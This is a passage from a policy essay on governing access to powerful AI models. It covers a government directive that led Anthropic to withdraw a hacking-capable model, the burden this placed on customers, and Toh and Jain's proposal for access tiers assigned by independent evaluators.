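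These events show that a decision about access doesn't become accountable just because a government makes it. They don't refute the reply, because a legislature could still pass such rules. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### When a hosted model disappears

Anthropic withdrew both models from all users on the day it received the directive. Meta could not have done this with LLaMA. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, withdrawing it so quickly might have prevented serious attacks.

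The withdrawal was fast, but it excluded everyone. The government wanted to exclude only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had never asked ordinary users for their nationality. To follow the directive more exactly, it would have needed identity documents from what it said were hundreds of millions of users. Collecting them in advance would have greatly reduced users' privacy to prepare for an order that might never come. Companies in the vetted programmes already provide such documents, which makes narrower restrictions easier there.

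Customers bore much of the burden. The National Law Review points out that even companies with only American staff could lose the service. A company with foreign employees might also break the rules if one of its internal tools passed their requests to Fable 5 without their knowledge. Fable 5's customers got no notice, whereas OpenAI had given Rohrer one day and Codex users three.

They could at least fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the directive did not cover. A customer can prepare for such a withdrawal by testing its product on a second model, preferably one from another company, as Latitude did when it rebuilt AI Dungeon. Even an orderly government review may affect customers' plans, because the 30-day window could delay access to new capabilities, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

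Shevlane's second reply also looks incomplete here. Someone running a downloaded model in June did not have to worry about a message from Anthropic or a letter from the Commerce Department. Shevlane is right that this person had no power over the rules for everyone else, but neither did Fable 5's customers, who also lost the freedom to use the model. I would not expect this argument for downloadable models to outweigh the danger of publishing the weights of a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities. It is stronger for less dangerous models, where a sudden loss of service may be the greater risk.

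### Taking the decision away from developers

Even without government intervention, developers' choices affect which security companies can compete. Axios reported that by early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access suits developers commercially, since they can keep dangerous abilities from most people and still sell them to some. Anthropic has its own code-scanning product, so it may have to decide whether to give a competitor access.

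Toh and Jain propose that outside bodies define the tiers of access instead. The first tier, for learning, would give almost anyone access to deliberately limited models. The second, for research and development, would require identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. The third, for the most capable models, would be open only to vetted organisations with a suitable purpose. A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared use and safety record. A model would go in the highest tier that any of these four indicates, so a developer could not get a powerful hacking model into the first tier by calling it educational.

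Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but unverified. Legislators can set thresholds, which have authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes, together with an international standards body like the one that maintains the internet's technical protocols.

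A published standard of this kind would help a small security company that now has to persuade a potential competitor to give it access. But the standard might be stricter than Anthropic or the US government has been. Fable 5 is a frontier model with safeguards added, and under Toh and Jain's rule its underlying capability would probably put it in the third tier, which is closed to the general public.

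The evaluators would need to be independent of the government as well as the companies. CAISI, the obvious American candidate, tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the 12 June directive.
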